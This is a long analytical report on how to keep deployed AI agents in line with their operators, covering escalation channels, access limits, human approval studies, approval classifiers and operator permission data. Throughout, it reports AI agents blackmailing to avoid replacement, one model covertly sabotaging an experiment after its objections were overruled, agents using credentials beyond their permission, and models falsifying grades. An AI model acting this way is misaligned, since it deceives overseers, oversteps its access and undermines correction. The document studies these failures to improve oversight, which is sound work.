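Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the most blatant shortcuts in these tests, such as grabbing credentials to get past a login page. A model can therefore commit fewer of the violations its developer watches most closely and still get worse at staying within its task.

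In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic did find that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in Anthropic's chat app, but that test did not involve an agent whose goal conflicted with its operator's.

### A permitted way to object

A prohibition rules out certain responses to a problem but leaves the problem in place. Companies handle a similar difficulty with employees partly by giving them a grievance procedure or a confidential line to report concerns. An escalation channel gives an agent an approved way to raise a concern with someone who can pause events and review them.

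The organisation Wiser Human tested measures of this kind in Anthropic's blackmail scenario without retraining the models. It borrowed the measures, which included escalation channels and compliance bulletins, from programmes that companies use against insider threats. Across ten models, the best-performing measure reduced the blackmail rate from 38.7% to 0.85%.

This is a far larger proportional drop than Anthropic achieved with its prohibitions, although the two groups tested different sets of models. Wiser Human says that its key findings held for all ten models it tested. But if each model had the same number of runs, an average rate of 0.85% could mean that nine models never blackmailed anyone and the tenth did so in 8.5% of runs.

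Wiser Human's summary doesn't give separate rates for each measure or specify exactly what Alex was promised if it used the escalation channel. If raising a concern automatically postponed the shutdown, the channel would give Alex much of what blackmail was meant to achieve, and the operator would be letting its software delay its own replacement. If Alex was promised only that someone would read the complaint, the same result would be more impressive, and the operator would give up less.

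Anthropic deliberately made blackmail look like the only option left, so adding an ethical option, the escalation channel, should reduce blackmail almost automatically. The size of the effect may therefore partly reflect the test's design. That is also a reason to adopt the measure, because an operator can't guarantee that its agent will never face a situation where harmful action looks like the only option, but it can give the agent someone to write to.

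In the 2026 grading test by Lynch and colleagues, models also gave far fewer false answers when they could decline the task.

The effect of the escalation channel is less clear when the agent's objection is rejected. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario about removing a model's capacity for introspection, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected twice. The project leader then restricted its right to post objections and told it the decision was final. In one run, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it needed to "intervene subtly". It then secretly nullified the experiment.

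The agent had a channel for objections, but the operator closed it when the objections became inconvenient. A channel that stayed open might have worked better, but no operator can promise to agree with every complaint. To test whether an open channel works better, the blackmail scenario would have to let the reviewer reject the appeal and give the agent time to react.

Wiser Human is also concerned that an agent working on longer tasks could use its reports selectively, for instance to discredit a manager who might later limit its autonomy. The importer's directors would then need to check the agent's complaint about the IT manager as carefully as if it came from a colleague competing for his job.

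### Limits on what an agent can read

Anthropic's advice on access has much less experimental support. A brief search found no experiment that varied how much data an agent could read and measured how often it acted against its operator. In Anthropic's study, models that had access to secrets but no motive to misuse them almost never did so. That result doesn't show how much harm restricting access would prevent when a model does have a motive.

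The nearest evidence comes from Mouzouni, who varied how easily an agent could reach a forbidden shortcut. With the puzzle wording, Claude Sonnet 4 went after a secret that a single command would reveal in 68% of trials. When the shortcut was a hidden file it had to search for, the rate was 40%, and when it was a setting buried in a configuration file, the rate was 2%. Even with a plain job description and the rule about respecting access policies, the agent went after the easiest secret in 12% of trials. This pattern fits the idea that agents misuse what is easy to get, although the agent was trying to pass a test, not to gain leverage over a person, and it could have reached all three shortcuts if it looked hard enough.

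The case for need-to-know access, which limits an agent to the data and tools its task requires, rests mainly on reasoning. An agent needs embarrassing information to blackmail someone and a document to leak. If the importer's agent can't open the directors' mailboxes, it has neither, regardless of what its system prompt says or how well it reasons. The restriction keeps working when the importer changes models, so the importer doesn't need to find out how the new model reacts to a prohibition. It may also keep the agent from learning of a conflict.

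This reasoning holds only for data that the agent doesn't need. A payroll agent must read salaries, and an agent that screens directors' mail for fraud must read that mail. Restricting access in such jobs either stops the agent from working or leaves it able to read the sensitive material. An agent may also find another way to the material, as Opus 4.6 did when it used a colleague's misplaced access token, so the company has to block access in its systems as well as forbid it in the agent's instructions.

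Restricting access is also harder for agents than for conventional software. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent is valuable because it can choose its own steps, which tempts developers to give it a wide range of tools and credentials at the start. The paper separates several decisions that a single permission tends to merge. For the importer, they would be:

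- whether the agent can see the email tool at all;
- whether the current step requires it;
- which recipient and which message the agent may put into it;
- how much of a retrieved record the agent sees, for example an order with the customer's bank details removed;
- how much of its authority it may pass to another agent that helps with part of the task.

Controls this detailed could let a payroll agent check one employee's overtime without seeing everyone's salary. Newer systems try to adjust permissions as the agent works. One, PAuth, derives them from the wording of each task. But wording can be ambiguous, and someone who manipulates the request may get more access than the operator intended.

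The system can also err by refusing legitimate requests. If it denies the importer's agent a delivery schedule, a clerk has to step in, and after ten such refusals in a week the importer may well restore full access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging such systems by their false refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. It notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

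Checking each agent separately can miss risks that arise when their permissions combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how this may happen among several agents in a company. Suppose one of the importer's agents reads the directors' mail and saves summaries in a shared folder, and another can read that folder and email customers. Neither has both the secrets and a way to send them out, but together they do. The paper also observes that existing work on restricting agents concentrates on isolating them, authorising their tool use and testing them against attacks. Success against an outside attacker doesn't establish that these systems would restrain an agent with its own motive, though they may well do so.

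### From 2025 models to current ones

The prohibition and escalation results come from Anthropic's 2025 scenarios, and the main models tested are now old. Current models often don't misbehave in those scenarios at all. Anthropic measured a blackmail rate near zero for Opus 4.6, and the rate stayed there when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test.

That result is less conclusive than it looks, because a tool the researchers used to translate the model's internal activity into text indicated that Opus 4.6 very often recognised the blackmail scenario as a test without saying so. Suppression reduced this unspoken recognition but left it fairly common.

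*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an outside study of prompts meant to improve ethical reasoning, also found no harmful actions when it reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios in 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompt. Some combinations had only three runs, and some answers hit the length limit before the model reached a final decision. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

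The rate is already zero for these models in the original scenarios, so operators can no longer use those scenarios to test whether a prohibition or an escalation channel helps. The direction of the 2025 results may well hold for other conflicts, but the percentages are a poor guide. Models from the same year reacted very differently to identical wording, and OpenAI's written confirmation policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than GPT-6 Astra. Operators that rely on a carefully worded prompt therefore have reason to retest it whenever they change models.

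Researchers could test these precautions again using the newer scenarios from Lynch and colleagues, which still provoke misbehaviour in recent models. They would need more than the original study's 20 runs per model. With only 20 runs, a prohibition that cut a model's misbehaviour rate from 40% to 20% would reduce the number of runs with misbehaviour from 8 to 4, a difference that chance could easily produce.

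## Tests of human approval

In June 2025, Anthropic advised having a person approve irreversible actions. This works only if the person notices when something is wrong, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how often that happens.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one of the agent's ordinary permission requests was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

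Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges each action in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. That leaves 110 commands that got past both. If these testers had reviewed everything auto mode let through, the total caught would have risen only to 89.6%.

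The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue, but it can't explain why even fresh testers missed five commands in six. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

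The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad approval, and some may have assumed that a study would not let them destroy anything. A developer with a real database at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, so it isn't obvious whether developers would do better or worse in their own work.

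The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that oversteps in real work usually does something related to its task. The test may therefore be easier than real work for both people and the classifier. The result covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%. A fair comparison must also include how often people and the classifier block harmless actions, which Anthropic measured for the classifier in a separate test.

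Anthropic was evaluating its own replacement for manual approval, and it had a commercial reason to favour it, since it reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. Still, a few favourable choices in the test's design can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. In an independent commentary, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

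### What the reviewer can see

Independent experiments suggest that people miss harmful requests partly because the requests contain too little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent had filled the file with the raw invoices several steps earlier.

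In one experiment, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and also adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier events reduced it to 32.5%. Presenting the same facts as a statement of the consequence lowered it to 24.2%, though chance could explain that last reduction. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence display, compared with 16 with the conventional prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

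Even with the conventional prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of the harmful requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were harmful, so they had learned to expect trouble, unlike an employee whose agent has behaved well for a month.

Most products give users little information when asking for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in deployed systems show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, including some of those 31, the user had let the agent act without asking.

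A mail agent's requests may be easier to judge than a programming agent's. If Alex had needed a clerk's approval to send the message, the clerk would have read a plain-English threat to reveal an affair and would have needed little technical knowledge to stop it. A leak is harder to spot, because an attachment sent to a familiar supplier can have an ordinary name such as report.csv.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions.

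Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it two times in three. In a third group, an AI model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It correctly referred all seven, but people approved them 46% of the time.

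Some of those approvals were probably sensible. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but few would mind it, and no real money was at stake. But when a system finds the right action and then asks a person about it, the outcome still depends on the person's answer.

### Fatigue and the number of requests

In a survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warning staff about the danger may not be enough. The survey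 didn't test whether tiredness was the cause.

Asking a human reviewer to approve every action could be less safe than asking about fewer if the reviewer's attention runs out. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 possible agent actions and a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a limit and then gets worse with each further request. With a limit of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of all actions.

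That result follows from the assumed decline, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted the curve to data from real people. Anthropic's testers also declined, but they started at 17%, while Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100%. If real reviewers start out that poor, giving them fewer requests will help less than the simulation implies. There is also some evidence for selective review that doesn't come from simulating fatigue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which referring selected cases to people caught about 15% more than spreading oversight across all cases, at the same rate of false alarms.

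### Handing the decision to a classifier

Auto mode removes most approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second AI model, the classifier, checks proposed actions against what the user asked for and a list of dangerous kinds of action, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person for approval.

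The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents inside Anthropic. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. Anthropic called switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who had been approving every action carefully.

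Results from outside tests vary with the difficulty of the cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They say that these tasks differ from ordinary use and that the result does not contradict Anthropic's figure. Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic says the classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

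None of these tests involved an agent with a motive of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, and says blocking the action is the right defence whatever the cause. That is reasonable, since a deliberate leak looks much like an accidental one to the classifier. But the classifier is itself a Claude model, and in Lynch and colleagues' tests, Claude models gave false grades when honest grades would have led to outcomes that conflicted with their preferences.

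### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

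These are real projects with real consequences, which the experiment lacked. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they could mislead if the safety systems flag sessions in one mode more readily than in the other. For example, if they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 400 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 10 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers that would rule this out.

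Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was optional at the time, and those who turned it on may have been more experienced. They may also have followed Anthropic's advice and gone back to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse even if it had prevented some of the harm. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's result but adds little evidence for it.

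### From an option to the default

Anthropic had introduced auto mode by the start of April 2026 as a preview that users had to turn on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, replacing requests for approval before any change. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

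In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on those three plans, although its published evidence covered only Claude Code. A classifier's accuracy in judging computer commands may not predict its accuracy in judging an email to a colleague.

The handbook lists Anthropic's toolkit, which operators use to build their own agents, among the exceptions that still start with manual approval. The furniture importer's mail agent would therefore have no classifier unless someone set one up.

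Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. This is narrower than its 2025 advice, which covered every action with irreversible consequences. It also rests on the assumption that someone reviewing a few important changes will do much better than someone clicking through dozens of routine ones. The 1,053-tester study didn't examine that assumption.

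### Approving a plan

An agent can ask for approval less often by having the person approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for single actions, so they evidently give plans more thought. They don't necessarily catch more harm, because a user may reject a safe plan for being too complicated.

A plan can also have errors that are hard to see. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an early agent on tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Their involvement helped to repair faulty plans, but plausible plans also led them to trust the agent when it was wrong. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work, and several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, though an agent may not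 keep to its plan.

Software can close part of that gap by holding the agent to what the person approved. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which a scientist signs off once on the samples an agent may use, its objective, its method and its budget, and the system checks every later step against those limits. The importer's clerk could similarly approve payments to three named suppliers up to a fixed total, and the payment system would reject any other payment.

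### Approving only what matters

The other way is to ask for approval only before consequential actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets agents read logs freely but always asks before they submit a job to run, even if the user has turned off routine confirmations. Some of Anthropic's customers make similar distinctions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each step by hand when Claude works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people, a rule that would have required a person to approve Alex's messages to Johnson.

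The approval also has to come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each code change. For 71 of the 263 changes made under the rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

To see how much selection could help, suppose the importer's agent makes 200 requests in a day. Of these, 198 are to look up stock or file a message. The other two are consequential requests, one to make a payment to a new bank account and one to email the directors' plans to an outsider. Suppose both are harmful and come late in the day, and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the other.

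| Check | Requests the clerk sees | Chance of stopping each | Both stopped | Neither stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves everything, at the testers' rate after 50 requests | 200 | 5% | 0.25% | 90% |
| Clerk approves only the two, at the testers' early rate | 2 | 17% | 3% | 69% |
| Clerk approves only the two, with the history and consequence displayed | 2 | 76% | 57% | 6% |
| Classifier blocks, at its rate in the tester study | 0 | 89% | 79% | 1% |

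The rates come from different experiments with different harmful actions, so the table isn't a ranking. At 16 seconds a request, the clerk would need about 53 minutes to review everything, and she would almost certainly approve at least one of the two harmful ones. If she reviewed only those two, she would save nearly all of that time, but at the testers' early rate she would still miss at least one 97% of the time. She does much better in the third row, where she can see what the action would do, though the volunteers behind that figure were also expecting trouble.

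The second and third rows also assume that someone has picked out the right two requests. A fixed rule covering payments and outside emails would include both, but it would also stop every reply to a customer. A classifier could be more selective, and at a false alarm rate of 0.4% it would hold up less than one of the 198 routine requests a day. But it can't determine whether a supplier really has changed banks. The importer could let the classifier block outright any request to send directors' files outside the company, and leave payments to the clerk, with the supplier's old account number beside the new one.

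## Usage logs and settings: how operators run their agents

Experiments can measure how well a precaution works, but finding out whether operators use it requires records from real deployments, which are scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and research on what people actually do is only beginning. Much of the public data comes from developers, who can see part of their customers' traffic, and from security companies, which have a commercial interest in finding problems.

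### What would count as following the advice

An operator that follows the advice on approval should have a log of its agent's consequential actions, showing who approved each one beforehand and what that person could see. A person's presence somewhere in the session isn't enough. Strictly, a classifier's decision doesn't count either, because Anthropic advised human approval in June 2025. A programmer who leaves Claude Code in auto mode today is using Anthropic's default setting but not following its 2025 advice on irreversible actions.

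To check access, the operator would need a list of everything the agent can open, including through other people's accounts. The operator could then compare that list with what the task requires and with what the agent's users are entitled to know. A log of the files the agent has opened would help identify unused permissions, but it can't replace the list, because the agent may be able to open files it never has, such as those in the payroll folder.

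The goals an operator gives an agent are recorded in the system prompt and any other instructions, including all earlier versions. Someone would have to read these and judge whether they put one aim above everything else. Mild wording wouldn't prove that the operator had taken any advice, since most people setting up a mail agent would never think of writing "nothing else matters".

OpenAI says it keeps some of these records for its own use of Codex. It limits what the agents can access, specifies when a person must approve an action, and keeps telemetry (automatic records of activity) that helps explain what an agent did. Public data on other operators covers only parts of this.

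### Nearly a million tool calls

The broadest evidence is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API. A tool call is a single request by a model to use a tool, such as one to open a file or send an email. Claude read each call with the system prompt and the conversation so far, and judged how risky the action was and how independently the agent was working.

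By these judgements, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible calls. Anthropic had advised human approval for such actions, but the published averages don't show whether these calls received it. About 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement, and these could include all, some or none of the irreversible ones. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing the rate of human involvement for the irreversible calls alone.

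Even that would not be an approval rate, because a person can be involved "in some way" without approving an action. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For example, it may count the person who wrote a message that an agent is moderating, even though that person isn't steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

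There may also be review that Anthropic can't see. If the furniture importer's agent calls a tool named "send email", the importer's software might put the message in a queue for the clerk, which would look the same from the API as sending it. Anthropic also can't tell whether the financial trades that agents order take place, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls are tests.

The sample counts individual calls, so an agent that edits files 300 times has 300 times the weight of one that sends a single email. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher for mail agents, because their job is to send email. But if the 0.8% figure held for an agent making 200 calls a day, the operator would have to approve only one or two of them a day, which is a small burden.

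The researchers also grouped similar calls and scored each group from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Agents that watched email for urgent business messages scored 7.5 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scores are based on single actions, and Anthropic couldn't link API calls into longer sequences. Most of what Alex did before it found the affair would have looked like routine mail handling if scored one action at a time.

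People were less involved in harder tasks. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

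### Programmers and their permission settings

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, where the person who sets the permissions usually also uses the agent. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experience may not fully explain this. The data covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

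Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

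Monitoring is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which a programmer can usually test and undo. It is a poor substitute for approving irreversible actions, because an email is sent before anyone can interrupt. Much of the interrupting also seems to have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

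Claude also stops on its own, and 11% of those stops were to get approval or confirmation. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These stops give people another chance to intervene, but the model determines when they happen.

In August 2026 Anthropic published newer figures to support making auto mode the default. Users approved 97% of single requests and 61% of plans, which Anthropic thinks suggests that many people approve requests by reflex. That may be true, but the 97% rate alone is weak evidence, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that an automatic reviewer at Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. It therefore approves about 96%, almost the same share as Claude Code's users,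 even though software doesn't get tired. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of inattention.

The settings are more revealing because they show where users had chosen not to be asked for permission. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June 2026, 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

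Nearly half of active users of the command-line version (49.5%) had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a request for approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. About half of active users had given Claude permission to do almost anything on their computers in the first case, and about a quarter in the second.

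The security company UpGuard (2026) found the same habit when it examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. It counted what each file let the agent do without asking.

| Permission | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Delete files with the standard delete command | 22.2% |
| Exchange data with any web address using a common download tool | 21.3% |
| Send code changes to an online repository | 19.7% |
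| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Open a shell and run any command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained any rule forbidding an action. Deleting files can be irreversible, and sending code to a shared repository affects other people, so these users had waived approval for some of the actions that most need it.

The percentages probably overstate how common this is among all users. Claude Code offers to save a permission when someone repeatedly allows the same action, so people who have never accepted such an offer may have no file to count. Developers also normally keep these files private, and those who published them may be less careful than most. But UpGuard collected its files by January 2026, and broad permissions have spread since then, according to Anthropic's figures.

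Anthropic encouraged a milder version of this habit in 2025, when it recommended lists of permitted commands for frequently used safe commands as a remedy for "prompt fatigue". Permission to run any Python program goes well beyond that. Auto mode now suspends such broad rules so that its classifier can check the commands, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Some developers write their restrictions in plain English instead. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions to Claude Code. An AI classifier found 870 security rules in 201 of the files. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a built-in setting that could enforce them, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a permission setting can enforce "commit and push only when asked", but no built-in setting can enforce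 "never commit secrets", because none checks file contents for secrets.

About a third of the 870 rules concerned authorisation or approval, and even by the classifier's generous count, only 7% of those had a matching setting. These figures are rough because the classifier and a human reader often disagreed about which category a rule belonged to. Yan also measured whether a setting existed, not whether anyone had turned it on, and some teams may enforce their rules with other software. Still, many of these developers evidently wanted limits on their agents and wrote them in a form that works only if the model obeys. In Anthropic's espionage test, a written rule against disclosing confidential information failed in three-quarters of runs.

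### Agents that businesses run for others

A business that runs an agent for customers or staff may be more cautious than a programmer who lets Claude delete files. The programmer mostly risks their own work, while the business makes that choice for people who never see the settings.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found signs that it does. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

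A limit on steps doesn't ensure that a human approves consequential actions, because an agent can read an inbox, write a threat and send it in three steps. The practices described in the interviews come closer to what Anthropic advised. One team's agent recommended repairs to computer systems, and engineers carried them out. Another agent wrote bug reports but couldn't change the live system. Teams whose agents served outsiders used especially tight controls, including mandatory human approval at critical steps. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely.

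Many teams deployed their agents to employees first, because mistakes inside the company do less damage and experts are on hand to catch them. This is a sensible precaution against errors, but it helps less with agentic misalignment, since an internal agent is more likely to see company secrets and to learn that it will be replaced, as Alex did.

These teams were probably more careful than average. Many came through the researchers' professional networks, and all had agreed to talk about systems that had reached at least the pilot stage. The 68% figure is based on 60 answers, so its margin of error is about 12 points. Models have since become far more capable, so some of the limits may be looser now. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

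Some companies have moved approval to the end of the work. At Adobe, according to Anthropic, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in auto mode, and engineers then review the finished changes. If nothing is published before that review, a person still approves the step that matters most to Adobe's customers. But the review covers only the finished pages, so it can't undo anything harmful the agent did while building them. The example shows that this arrangement is possible, but Anthropic chose it to promote auto mode, so it isn't evidence that the arrangement is common.

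### Whose access the agents use

Agents' access matters more as their tools become more powerful. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, analysed 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their usage from download counts. Tools that can change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions, because most changes to files can be undone. However, download counts don't show whether an agent used the tool.

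General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove much of the increase. Without further controls, an operator can hardly limit such a tool to what the task requires, because a browser may have access to every site where its user is logged in.

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. That doesn't necessarily breach the advice on access, because many tasks need such data. One team gave its agent the same permissions as its user, so the agent can't tell people anything they couldn't have looked up themselves. This is close to what Anthropic recommends.

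Agents that employees set up on their own often use the employee's credentials and can reach whatever that employee can, though some have their own accounts. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* describes this pattern, citing telemetry from a 2026 report by the company Nudge Security. Among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44% had more than ten.

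Suppose a sales manager at the importer builds an agent that looks up customers' orders using his own login. While only he uses it, it passes Anthropic's test, because he is already allowed to see everything it can read. It fails the stricter test of least privilege, because his login also gives it access to his mailbox, which it doesn't need for looking up orders. If he shares the agent with the clerks, it fails both tests. If he moves to another department, the agent may keep the access he had in his old job.

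An agent on a borrowed login does have a person's controls, as OpenAI recommends, but they fit its creator's job and not its own.

Borrowed logins also make approvals hard to trace, because the company's logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name. If the manager's agent emailed a customer list to a competitor, the importer couldn't easily tell whether the manager had sent it, approved it or known nothing about it.

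Many of the connections begin when an employee clicks "allow" to let an AI tool read email or files. The permission lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. Of the organisations, 74% had at least one such connection to Anthropic and 67% had at least one to OpenAI, most commonly through Google Workspace.

Nudge Security (2026) sells security governance for AI, and its customers may not be typical. Help Net Security gives no figure for how many agents run on borrowed credentials or how many have more access than they need. The telemetry is good evidence that the practice exists across several widely used platforms, but we can't tell from it how often operators follow the advice on access.

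### How operators word goals

Researchers have studied thousands of system prompts and configuration files, but nobody appears to have measured how often operators give their agents strongly worded goals.

The closest attempt is *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), which analysed 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies. A simple program assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety. It also picked out 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "CRITICAL" or "NEVER". The most common subject was how to use tools, with 639 lines, while only 56 lines concerned harmful content.

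A prompt can use this kind of emphasis without giving the agent a strong goal. An instruction that the agent must NEVER skip the search tool is forceful, but it gives the agent no aim to defend against its operator. The vending-machine prompt, which told the model to "do what it takes to maximize profits", contains none of the emphatic words that Patsakis and colleagues list. Counting capital letters would flag many harmless prompts and could miss the one that Anthropic warned about.

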